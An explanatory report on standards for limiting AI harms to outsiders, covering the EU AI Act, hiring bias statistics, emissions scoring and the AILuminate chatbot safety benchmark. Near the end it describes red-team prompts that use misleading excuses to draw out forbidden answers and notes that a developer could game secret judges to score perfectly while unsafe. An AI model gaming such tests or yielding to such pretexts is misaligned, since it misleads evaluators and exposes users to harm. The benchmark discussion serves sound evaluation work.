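# Product and process standards for limiting AI externalities and monitoring societal harm after release

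## What are product standards, process standards and externalities?

A standard is an agreed document that sets requirements or methods for a product or an organisation. Following one is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. Standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, the way a laptop connects to a Wi-Fi router, and the steps a carmaker follows to keep faulty electronics from causing a crash. Standards bodies now write them for artificial intelligence too, and the European Union has built much of its AI law around them.

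A product standard applies to the AI system itself, which can be tested against it. For example, it might cap a face-recognition system's error rate for every age group. A process standard applies to what an organisation does, such as how it assesses risks before release, who reads the complaints, and how it monitors the system in use. In *Standards for AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Cihon (2019) notes that process standards need not add to the cost of each new version of a product, because they govern how the firm makes all of its versions. This is useful in a field where a company may replace its model every few months. But a company can carry out every prescribed step and still release a harmful system.

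### Harm to outsiders and harm to users

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect, such as the harm from factory smoke. When an employer buys an AI program that sorts job applications, the employer and the software company both agree to the deal. An applicant whom the program wrongly rejects had no part in it, and the loss appears in neither company's accounts. Many such harms are also societal harms, meaning damage to interests that a society protects in common, such as equal treatment or fair elections. Societal harms often become visible only in aggregate, so a pattern across ten thousand applications may be strong evidence of a problem that is hard to detect from one rejection.

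To see why the market does not correct this, suppose a safeguard costs a firm 3 for each copy it sells and prevents harm to outsiders worth 5, but buyers won't pay extra for it because it doesn't benefit them. Installing it would leave society as a whole better off by 2 but the firm worse off by 3, so the firm leaves it out. A competitor that installs it anyway has to charge more than its rivals or accept a thinner margin, which is why no firm adopts the safeguard alone.

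If the same harm falls on the buyer instead, a buyer who knows about the safeguard will pay up to 5 more for a product that has it. The firm can raise its price by 4, spend 3 on the safeguard and keep 1, so nobody has to force it to add the safeguard. Buyers often don't know, and someone who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad. A label or a published test result can partly correct this failure of information. A label on the hiring program doesn't help the applicant, because the applicant doesn't choose the program.

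In the first case, the firm will change its decision only if leaving out the safeguard costs it more than 3. A fine could impose that cost, as could a large customer that refuses to buy without a certificate. Checking also costs money, and if audits and paperwork come to more than 2 per copy, they cancel out society's gain. The figure of 5 is also much harder to estimate in practice, because the people harmed are scattered and may not know that an AI system was involved.

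### Cihon's grid

Cihon classifies standards in two ways. The first is by what they cover, either a product or a management process. The second is by firms' incentives to follow them, which distinguishes "network" standards from "enforced" standards.

Network standards apply where a benefit grows as more people do the same thing. A phone that can call every other phone is worth more than one that can call only its own model. Economists model this as a coordination game in which each firm wants to match the others and, once a standard exists, none gains by leaving it. Some firms may profit more than others from the standard that wins, but all do better than they would without one. Firms may need an institution to establish such a standard, but they don't need one to police it.

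Enforced standards deal with negative externalities, which Cihon models as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even though all would do better by cooperating. The numbers above fit this game if two firms harm each other, such as two factories that draw water from the lake they both pollute. If both install the safeguard, each pays 3 and avoids harm worth 5, for a gain of 2. But each saves 3 by leaving the safeguard out, whatever the other does, so neither installs it and neither gains anything.

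AI harms to third parties are usually harder to control than this. If the whole 5 falls on the public, each firm is 3 poorer even when all of them comply, so an industry club has no motive of its own to police the rule. This fits Cihon's observation that the demand for such standards comes from regulators, purchasing companies and the public rather than from those who adopt them.

His examples for the four cells, somewhat shortened, are these:

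| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11); dimensions of shipping containers (ISO 668) | Quality management (ISO 9001); information security management (ISO/IEC 27001) |
| **Enforced** | Paper from sustainable sources (Forest Stewardship Council, with outside certification); the EU's CE marking for safety, health and environmental protection (national regulators punish violations) | Environmental management (ISO 14001, with outside certification); functional safety of road vehicles (ISO 26262, which carmakers need in order to meet safety rules and import criteria) |

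Enforcement in this sense need not involve the state. By 2017 ISO 14001 had spread to 171 countries, with more than 360,000 certifications, although certifying a single facility can cost more than $100,000. According to Cihon, firms paid because certification improved their reputation with environmental regulators, a benefit that uncertified firms did not get. Limiting a reward to firms that comply can serve the same purpose as a fine. Cihon acknowledges that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems, and the number of certificates doesn't measure how much pollution it prevented.

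The grid also implies that the further a standard's subject is from ordinary buying and selling, the harder it is to get firms to follow the standard without outside pressure. Most international standards are product standards that make things work together, which are the easiest kind to get firms to follow. Cihon thought that a process standard for safety in basic AI research, which customers never see, was unlikely to appear unless AI researchers made a concerted effort to produce one.

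A standard's row in the table can change, because it depends on how other institutions use the standard as well as on its content. ISO 9001, a quality management standard, is in the network row because it helps companies trust suppliers they have never met. The EU now has a quality management standard for AI, which belongs in the enforced row because it is backed by law.

### Who writes standards, and how they gain legal force

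Most bodies that write standards are not governments. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on information technology since 1987. The committee has published about 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format, and one of its subcommittees works on AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, is best known for its Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards and has a programme on the ethics of autonomous systems. Cihon found in 2019 that the ISO/IEC work on AI aimed mostly at market efficiency and the IEEE work at ethical concerns, and that the leading AI laboratories were largely missing from both.

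The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

None of these bodies can compel anyone to follow its standards. A standard gains force when a buyer writes it into a contract, or when a government requires it in public procurement or cites it in a statute. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade adds some pressure by obliging member states to base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist.

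The EU has a more elaborate process, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. The Commission, the EU's executive, sends the standards bodies a request listing the legal requirements to cover. Their committees draft the text, and Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write. After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. An annex shows which clause of the standard covers which legal requirement.

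A "harmonised standard" is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Only after its reference appears in the Official Journal does anyone who follows it get a "presumption of conformity". The product is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A company can ignore the standard and show compliance in some other way, but it must then make the whole case itself. The timing matters for the AI standards, which were published and cited months apart.

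### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, borrows its method from product safety law. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, this sets it apart from the EU's earlier digital laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must go through a conformity assessment, a check that the product or organisation meets the requirements. Either the company or an outside body does the assessment, depending on the type of system.

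The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The applicant is neither, so the harm to the applicant is an externality.

The AI Act's duties depend on how a system is used. The Act bans some practices outright, imposes almost no duties on most systems, and imposes the most on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or because its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring.

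In 2026 the EU prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This ban targets a nearly pure externality, since the person in the picture did not buy the system and does not use it. It covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The ban is due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

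### The 2026 amendment and the late standards

That ban came in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly delayed other parts of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new timetable. The Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

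According to the official text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament took its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member governments, gave its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July. European Parliament Research instead gives the adoption date as 29 May, probably a slip for 29 June. The regulation was published on 24 July, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July.

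Late standards were one of the stated reasons for the delay. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. An updated request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too. According to the amendment's preamble, the late standards and member states' slowness in setting up supervisory arrangements made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

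Waiting for standards is a fair position because the Act states its requirements in general terms. Without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of, say, adequate accuracy, and assessors could not compare the evidence from one company to the next. But waiting also harms the people the rules were meant to protect. In the earlier example, the firm keeps its 3 until December 2027 and outsiders go on bearing the 5. The arrangement also gives committees with no public mandate considerable unintended influence over when the law takes effect.

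By late October 2026 one harmonised standard had been published: EN 18286, which sets requirements for the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. European Parliament Research dates the publication to October, which matches the later legal step of referencing the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, lists the reference as in force from 14 October 2026 under the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Since then, providers that follow EN 18286 have been able to claim the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers.

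The bodies did not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, because the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system in the Act. There is also no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. As of October the Commission had not asked for one, and following the code of practice it recommends for those models does not give a presumption of conformity.

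The Commission requested standards in ten areas. One was quality management, which includes the procedures for monitoring a system after release. Others were accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and dataset quality, and in October the standards for these were still in development. So the only harmonised standard in place was a process standard. The maker of a CV-sorting program could use it to show that the company was properly run, but had no harmonised standard for showing that the program was accurate.

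## Which AI harms to outsiders can a standard address?

AI can harm outsiders other than the rejected job applicant. A household near a data centre may pay more for electricity, a songwriter may lose royalties to AI-generated tracks, and a translator may lose clients. These harms arise in different ways, so a standard that limits one may do nothing about another.

### Kolt's argument about diffuse harm

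The legal scholar Noam Kolt argued in 2024 that AI companies have little incentive to prevent harm that is spread thinly across society, because they compete on speed and bear only a fraction of the damage. Kolt gives the example of a coding tool that introduces a security hole. The programmer ends up with worse software, but the people who suffer most are those who run the software and never used the tool. Kolt compares their losses to the damage from carbon emissions.

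People harmed by insecure code from an AI coding tool may struggle to hold the tool's maker responsible, since the programmer who used the tool should have checked the code. Each victim may lose too little to take action even if their total loss is huge, and the total may be more than any company or insurer could pay. Programmers often can't judge how secure the code is, so they won't pay extra for a safer tool, and the tool's developers may not know how to build one.

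Kolt acknowledges that leading labs employ safety teams and have published shared advice on releasing language models, but finds that this advice mostly targets immediate risks. Kolt explains why firms won't prevent diffuse harm unprompted, but a standard wouldn't necessarily do better. If nobody knows how to build a safer tool, a standard can only keep the tool off the market. If a safer tool is possible, a tester can give the tool a thousand programming tasks and count the security holes in the code it writes, without finding anyone who was harmed.

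### A list of AI externalities

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list eight potential externalities, mainly to see which of them a government could tax. The list is useful for standards too, because it records what makes each harm hard to measure. This is a shortened version, with an extra column for how the harm arises:

| Harm | How it arises | Who bears the cost | Why it is hard to measure |
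|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for electricity and water | Resource use | Nearby residents | AI shares data centres with other computing |
| Emissions and electronic waste | Resource use | Ecosystems, future generations | AI's share of wider damage is unclear |
| Discrimination | Decisions about people | Protected groups | Single cases are hard to see or link to a system |
| Misinformation | Pollution of shared channels | Readers, platforms, public institutions | Effects are diffuse and rarely point to one output |
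| Replacement of workers | Structural change | Workers, governments | Ordinary productivity growth looks similar |
| Use and leaks of private data | Data collection, security failure | The people in the data | Harm may stay hidden until exposure |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | Victims of attacks | Nobody knows the damage before the misuse |
| Catastrophic risk | Misuse, loss of control | Society, future generations | Probabilities are speculative |

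The last two rows differ from the rest because the worst harm may not have happened yet. A developer can test whether a model helps with hacking, but there is no damage to count before the first attack. The list also has no separate row for harm that builds up as millions of people use AI, such as a gradual loss of skill.

### Four conditions

A product standard can limit one of these harms only if four conditions hold. Someone must be able to measure the harm, or something closely tied to it. Someone must also be able to trace the harm to a product, at least statistically. The maker must be able to reduce the harm by changing the product. Finally, the threshold must be defensible, meaning that a company whose product narrowly fails could not fairly call it arbitrary.

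A harm that fails one of these conditions may still suit a process standard, which can require a company to look for a problem that nobody can yet measure.

### Decisions about people

Decisions about people who did not choose the system come closest to meeting all four conditions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games, and models built by one vendor, pymetrics, used the results to determine whether to recommend them.

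Under US guidelines, the authorities may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Pymetrics passed this test when all positions were pooled. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The true figure is probably higher, because most applicants did not state their race.

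This harm can be measured and traced to particular models. Reducing it may be harder, since pymetrics already tried to remove bias from every model it built. The threshold has some legitimacy because pymetrics accepts it as the relevant one, but it also has political opponents. A 2025 executive order put the legal theory behind the threshold under scrutiny.

### Electricity, water and emissions

A standard could limit a data centre's pollution, but it can't restore a town's say over what gets built there. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. In an exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026)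 links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, while *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions land use and local control.

Electricity bills come closer to measuring harm than the votes do, since the votes show only how many people object. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A utility has to build for the demand it expects, and if data centres then use less, regulators may let it recover the cost from all its customers, including households that use no more electricity than before. Ohio's regulator responded with a rule that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, used or not, for up to 12 years.

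Meters record how much power and water a data centre uses, and operators can cut both, for instance with more efficient models or recycled water. Tracing the harm to a particular AI product is harder, because one data centre may run many models alongside ordinary cloud services. The right limit also depends on the place, since a litre of water matters more in a dry county than in a wet one. A limit for each site is therefore easier to defend than a limit for each chatbot answer.

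Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, argue that one can hardly weigh AI's environmental harms against its benefits globally, and that they need case-by-case analysis. That is a good reason not to give every AI system a single net environmental score, but it is not an argument against capping one site's water use.

### Crowded channels

AI can also harm outsiders by overloading a channel they share. Kolt recounts that soon after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned the chatbot's answers because they looked reliable, were often wrong, and were too numerous for the forum to check.

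ArXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, has since had a similar problem. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers, which take up so much of the volunteer moderators' time that other people's work can wait for days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

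Submissions are easy to count, but the count is a rough indicator of harm, because AI also speeds up good research. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based the cap on its moderators' time instead of the amount of science being done, when researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days. This is a fair complaint about the science, but the harm to other authors is the queue, and moderators' time determines its length, so the cap is not arbitrary. Its bigger weakness is that it treats a careful, prolific author the same as a careless one. The cap, which arXiv itself calls a stopgap, also puts no duty on the companies whose tools help write the papers.

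The music streaming service Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44% of uploads, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports for the company that the number was nearly 90,000 by October, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks drew only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Where musicians share a pool of royalties, a fraudulent stream takes money from the others unless the service catches it. Deezer withholds royalties for the ones it detects. The figures are Deezer's own, and the company sells its detection software, so it has some interest in making the problem look large.

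That software recognises tracks from the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, so a track can be linked to the product that made it. However, no particular number of tracks is too many, and the fraud is in the fake plays, not the music. Instead of limiting volume, a standard could require generators to put a detectable mark in every track. The threshold would then be a detection rate, which a laboratory can test.

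Applied to all five types, the four conditions give this result:

| How the harm arises | Measurable | Traceable to a product | Reducible by the maker | Defensible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | Yes, with data on groups | Yes | Yes, though not easily | Yes, but politically contested |
| Resource use | Yes, for a whole site | To a data centre more than to a model | Yes | For a site, given local conditions |
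| Crowded or polluted channels | Volume yes, quality less so | Sometimes; better for music than for text | Partly, by marking output | For the channel or the mark, not for volume |
| Build-up across many users | Rarely | Rarely | Partly, through design | No |
| Structural effects such as job loss | Poorly | Rarely | Mostly by making the product less useful | No |

### Dependence on a chatbot

Someone who lets a chatbot do all their writing may gradually lose the ability to write. Most of that harm falls on the user, but *Cognitive Debt* (2026), which models the problem mathematically, identifies a part that falls on everyone else. People with strong skills can catch AI's mistakes and train the next generation, and others benefit without paying for it. When users decide whether to practise a skill, they consider its future value to themselves but not this wider benefit.

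Suppose an hour of practice is worth 10 to the person who does it and 12 to society as a whole, including them. A user who skips the hour to save effort worth 11 gains 1, but society loses 1. The externality is the 2 in benefits that would have gone to other people. Competition can make the problem worse, because people whose colleagues rely heavily on AI may have to do the same to keep up, even if they would all prefer to use it less.

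This is a theoretical result, and estimating the 12 for real people would be very difficult because people use several chatbots and also lose skills for other reasons. A limit on hours of use would also be hard to justify, since one student may spend an hour learning from a chatbot while another has it do their homework. A standard could still require a design feature, such as a tutoring program that gives hints before answers, but someone would have to show that the feature preserves skills.

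### Job loss

When a program takes over a translator's work, the translator's loss is real, but many economists would call it a price effect rather than an externality. The loss comes through the market, and the client saves the money that the translator no longer earns, whereas nobody receives the value lost to damage from factory smoke.

Suppose a client used to pay a translator 100 for a job and now pays 20 for software that costs 20 to supply. The client gains 80. If the translator can earn 60 in the same time doing something else, the translator loses 40, so together they are 40 better off. A standard that blocked the switch would save the translator 40 and cost the client 80.

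Faivre and Cen agree that replacing workers is not in itself an externality, but argue that replacing them on a large scale can cause externalities. AI may devalue the same skill in many occupations at once, which makes it harder to change jobs. In the example, the 60 shrinks and the translator's loss grows. Governments may also have to pay more unemployment support while collecting less payroll tax. Faivre and Cen also cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that a firm that lays off workers ignores the sales other firms lose when those workers spend less.

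These effects come from the whole economy's use of AI, so testing a single translation program would not reveal them. Estimates of their size are often forecasts. Wendel cites an industry study which estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028, as much as €4 billion.

Higher electricity bills are partly a price effect too. If data centres bid up the price of power, households lose and power producers gain. But if a utility builds capacity for a data centre that never uses it, and households have to pay for that capacity, they bear a cost that someone else caused, which is much closer to a true externality.

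### Harm from products that each pass

In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. The models rejected an average of 41.8% of applications, so if the four decisions were independent, only about 3% of these applicants would be rejected every time. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, also more than chance would produce. This is partly because applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so different employers assessed them on the same results.

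Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were no more common than expected by chance. The comparison is imperfect because the two datasets cover different jobs and countries, but it suggests that the extra rejections come from using a single vendor.

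When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got recommendations from at least 52. But applicants would have to apply to at least 25 related positions to reduce the risk of being rejected from all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Each model could pass tests for accuracy and equal treatment while the same people kept being excluded. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses the argument that people excluded by such a system could reasonably reject it if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce exclusion without shifting it to someone else. This argument could justify a limit, but a standard based on it would have to cover all of a vendor's models together. If the models came from several vendors, no vendor could fix the problem alone.

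## How is a harm turned into a test that a product can pass or fail?

A harm can meet all four conditions in the previous section and still lack a usable test. A usable test needs instructions detailed enough that two laboratories following them should reach the same verdict. The European Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV and SARS-CoV-2 has this level of detail. According to *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), it sets how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, what to record, and which scores the product has to exceed.

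CEN and CENELEC call a requirement this precise "objectively verifiable". In early 2024, AI standards fell far short of this. The Commission's research body had assessed eight promising ones and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail.

### The parts of a product requirement

A complete requirement has an indicator, a unit of use, a test method, a threshold and a rule for retesting after updates. Kolt's example of a coding tool that introduces security holes shows why each part matters.

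The indicator is the quantity that stands in for the harm, in this case the number of security holes in the code the tool writes. A plain count gives a trivial flaw the same weight as one that exposes a million passwords, so the standard may have to weight holes by how serious they are. The tester then divides the indicator by the unit of use. Dividing by completed tasks rather than lines of code avoids rewarding a tool that pads its programs with harmless lines.

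The test method specifies which tasks the tool gets, what settings it runs with, and who checks the code. AI is harder to test because the same model can give different answers to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a laboratory can often get identical answers by fixing the random seed and the software versions, but then it isn't testing the tool as people use it. They propose calling a result reproducible if the measured property stays stable. Two laboratories could then get different code from the tool as long as they found about the same number of security holes, and each should report how much that number varied between runs.

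Older industries often derive the threshold from the risk. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems, assigns a system one of four levels according to the risk its failure poses, and the level determines the performance the system has to reach. Pouget and Zuhdi note that the IEEE's transparency standard for autonomous systems has five measurable tiers but doesn't link them to risk. A company can therefore use the standard to find out which tier its system meets, but not whether that tier is high enough.

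The retesting rule matters because a tool that passes in March may run on a different model by May. Repeating the full test after every change can cost too much, but a buyer may learn little about the new model from an old result. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to write down in advance which changes trigger a new evaluation. A provider that decided case by case could call every change minor. A rule might require a full retest when the provider retrains the model or offers it for a new purpose, and a shorter check after any other change.

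Three harms show how differently these choices can turn out:

| | Emissions | Unequal treatment | Harmful chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indicator** | Grams of CO2-equivalent | Ratio between two groups' selection rates | Share of answers that break written rules |
| **Unit of use** | One prompt | One application | One prompt with one answer |
| **Test method** | Metered or estimated energy use | Comparison of outcomes by group | Thousands of secret prompts and automated judges |
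| **Threshold** | None | 0.8 | Five grades, four of them relative to other models |
| **Retesting** | Same method before and after a change | No fixed rule | A grade covers one named system and one benchmark version |

### Emissions per prompt

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* gives a formula for the emissions that software causes per use. ISO/IEC (2024) published it as an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031. The formula is:

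SCI = (E × I + M) / R

- E is the electricity the software uses, in kilowatt-hours. It should cover all the hardware reserved for the software, including machines that sit idle.
- I is the carbon intensity of the local electricity grid, in grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour.
- M is the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware. This share depends on how long the software reserves a machine, as a fraction of the machine's life, and on how much of the machine it reserves.
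- R is the number of uses, in a unit that the company chooses, such as prompts, users or training runs.

Suppose a developer publishes a figure of 0.3 watt-hours per prompt, and one of its servers handles 1,000 prompts an hour. E for that hour is 0.3 kilowatt-hours. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, E × I is 120 grams. The specification's example for M is a device that accounts for 1,000 kilograms of emissions and lasts four years. One hour is 1/35,040 of its life, so M is about 28.5 grams if the device runs only the chatbot. The total is 148.5 grams for 1,000 prompts, or about 0.15 grams per prompt.

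The published 0.3 is the weak point in this calculation. The specification calls for including idle machines and cooling, so a developer that counts only its busiest chips will report a lower figure than one that follows it. Model training is on the specification's list of activities that a company may have to include, so two developers could treat it differently and publish figures that aren't comparable. The specification also allows estimates where measurements aren't available, but it requires companies to disclose what they included and how they calculated the score.

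The result also depends on where the software runs. On a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same chatbot on the same server would score about 0.04 grams. With a limit of 0.1 grams, it would pass in one country and fail in another. The specification counts a move to cleaner power as a real improvement, which it often is. But if the clean power would otherwise have gone to another customer, the move may only shift that customer to dirtier power. A score based on the grid's average intensity won't reflect this, but one based on a marginal figure, which estimates the emissions from the extra power the software needs, can. The specification allows either.

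Carbon credits and renewable energy certificates don't lower the score, so a company that buys certificates for all its electricity still has to use the local grid's emissions figure.

The specification sets no threshold, so it is a way to measure a product but not yet a requirement. Under its rules, a company that claims an improvement must calculate the old and new scores by the same method. A regulator or a large customer could use that rule to demand a lower score each year, or could set a maximum score.

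A limit per prompt doesn't cap total emissions. At 0.15 grams per prompt, a billion prompts a day cause 150 tonnes of emissions. If the developer halves the score to 0.075 grams but use triples, daily emissions rise by 50% to 225 tonnes, even though every prompt would now pass a limit twice as strict. The improvement may itself be one reason for the growth, because a more efficient model is cheaper to run. The Green Software Foundation describes the SCI as "a score rather than a total", and a limit on a whole data centre would control the total better.

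The choice of unit can mislead too. A chatbot that emits 0.1 grams per prompt and needs three prompts to finish a job scores better per prompt than one that emits 0.15 grams and needs only one, even though the first chatbot emits twice as much for the same job.

### Unequal selection rates

Suppose a hiring program recommends 30% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, or 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold in the US guidelines.

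Whether 0.75 means anything depends on the number of applicants. Statisticians usually work out the uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. With 50 applicants in each group, this comes to 0.277. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 0.75 and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 1.29. The data fit a program that recommends one group less than half as often as the other, and they also fit one that slightly favours the group that seems to lose out. With 5,000 applicants in each group the interval is about 0.71 to 0.79, which lies entirely below the line.

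A standard therefore needs a rule for uncertain results as well as a threshold. The simplest rule, failing any program whose measured ratio is below 0.8, would often fail programs that treat both groups the same. If a program recommends exactly 40% of each group in the long run, chance alone will push the ratio for one group or the other below 0.8 in roughly a third of tests with 50 applicants per group.

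The significance test in the US guidelines avoids most of these false alarms. But it will usually miss a program with a true ratio of 0.75 at a small employer, which has too few applicants for the difference to be statistically significant.

A stricter rule would make the provider show that the whole interval lies above 0.8. If the program recommends 38% of one group and 40% of the other, a ratio of 0.95, the provider would need data on a little over 400 applicants per group. A company that sells the same program to a hundred employers can probably find that many, but an employer that built its own program may not be able to.

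The choice between the last two rules depends on who should bear the risk when the evidence is inconclusive. Rejected applicants bear it if the test requires proof of a gap, while the provider bears it if the test requires proof that there is no large gap. The stricter rule will keep some fair programs off the market for lack of data, but it is better suited to limiting externalities because the provider can gather the evidence and the applicant can't.

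Pooling data from many employers makes the sample larger but can hide failures in particular jobs, as it did with pymetrics. A provider could pool data from employers who hire for nearly the same job, but a single figure for all jobs is too coarse.

The ratio also doesn't measure the absolute gap between selection rates or the quality of the selections. Rates of 3% and 4% give 0.75 as well, although the gap is one applicant in a hundred instead of ten. A program that picks people at random would score close to 1 with enough applicants, so a standard for hiring software needs a separate test of whether the program finds suitable people.

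A product that misses the threshold need not be banned automatically. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest the Commission could require further investigation when a job-evaluation system shows a consistent 20% disparity in scores between groups, and set a much lower threshold for systems that control access to medical care. New York City's hiring-audit law requires employers to publish the ratio between groups' results but sets no minimum.

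### Harmful chatbot answers

Harmful answers have no ready-made measure like grams or selection rates, so the people who design the test have to build a scale. The best-known attempt is AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from MLCommons. MLCommons is a nonprofit association of companies and researchers that grew out of a project to compare the speed of AI hardware. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, defamation, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm.

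*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a test that starts from written rules about what an answer may contain. For example, an answer may describe how fraud works but may not help anyone commit it. Three contractors then wrote 24,000 prompts that try to draw out forbidden answers. Half are for practice, and the other half form the official test, with 1,000 prompts for each hazard. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and offers a misleading excuse. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them, and holds others in reserve as replacements.

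Reading 12,000 answers by hand for every chatbot would be too slow, so a panel of language models does the judging. To train these judges, MLCommons had three people label each answer in a sample and took the majority view. It tuned the panel to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so the panel flags many harmless ones. MLCommons keeps the make-up of the panel secret because a developer that had the judges could use them to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score while the chatbot was still unsafe.

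The grade depends on the share of answers that break the rules. Except at the top, it compares this share with a reference score. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores. If the reference score is 2%, or 240 harmful answers out of 12,000, the grades work out like this:

| Grade | Rule | Harmful answers out of 12,000 |
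|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121–359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

A relative threshold is practical because nobody has to defend a particular number of harmful answers as safe enough. It also gets stricter as the state of the art improves. If the next small open models give only 120 harmful answers, a chatbot that gives 200 drops from Good to Fair without having changed. But if every model on the market is dangerous, the typical one still gets a Good. If a law required a grade of Good, the legal limit would tighten whenever somebody released a safer small model.

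To make a harm testable, a designer may leave part of it unchecked. Under these rules, judges check medical, legal, financial and election advice only for a disclaimer, not for accuracy. Two judges can easily agree on whether a disclaimer is there, but checking the advice would take a doctor or a lawyer. A chatbot can therefore recommend the wrong dose and still pass if it tells the user to see a doctor.

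### What the benchmark reports

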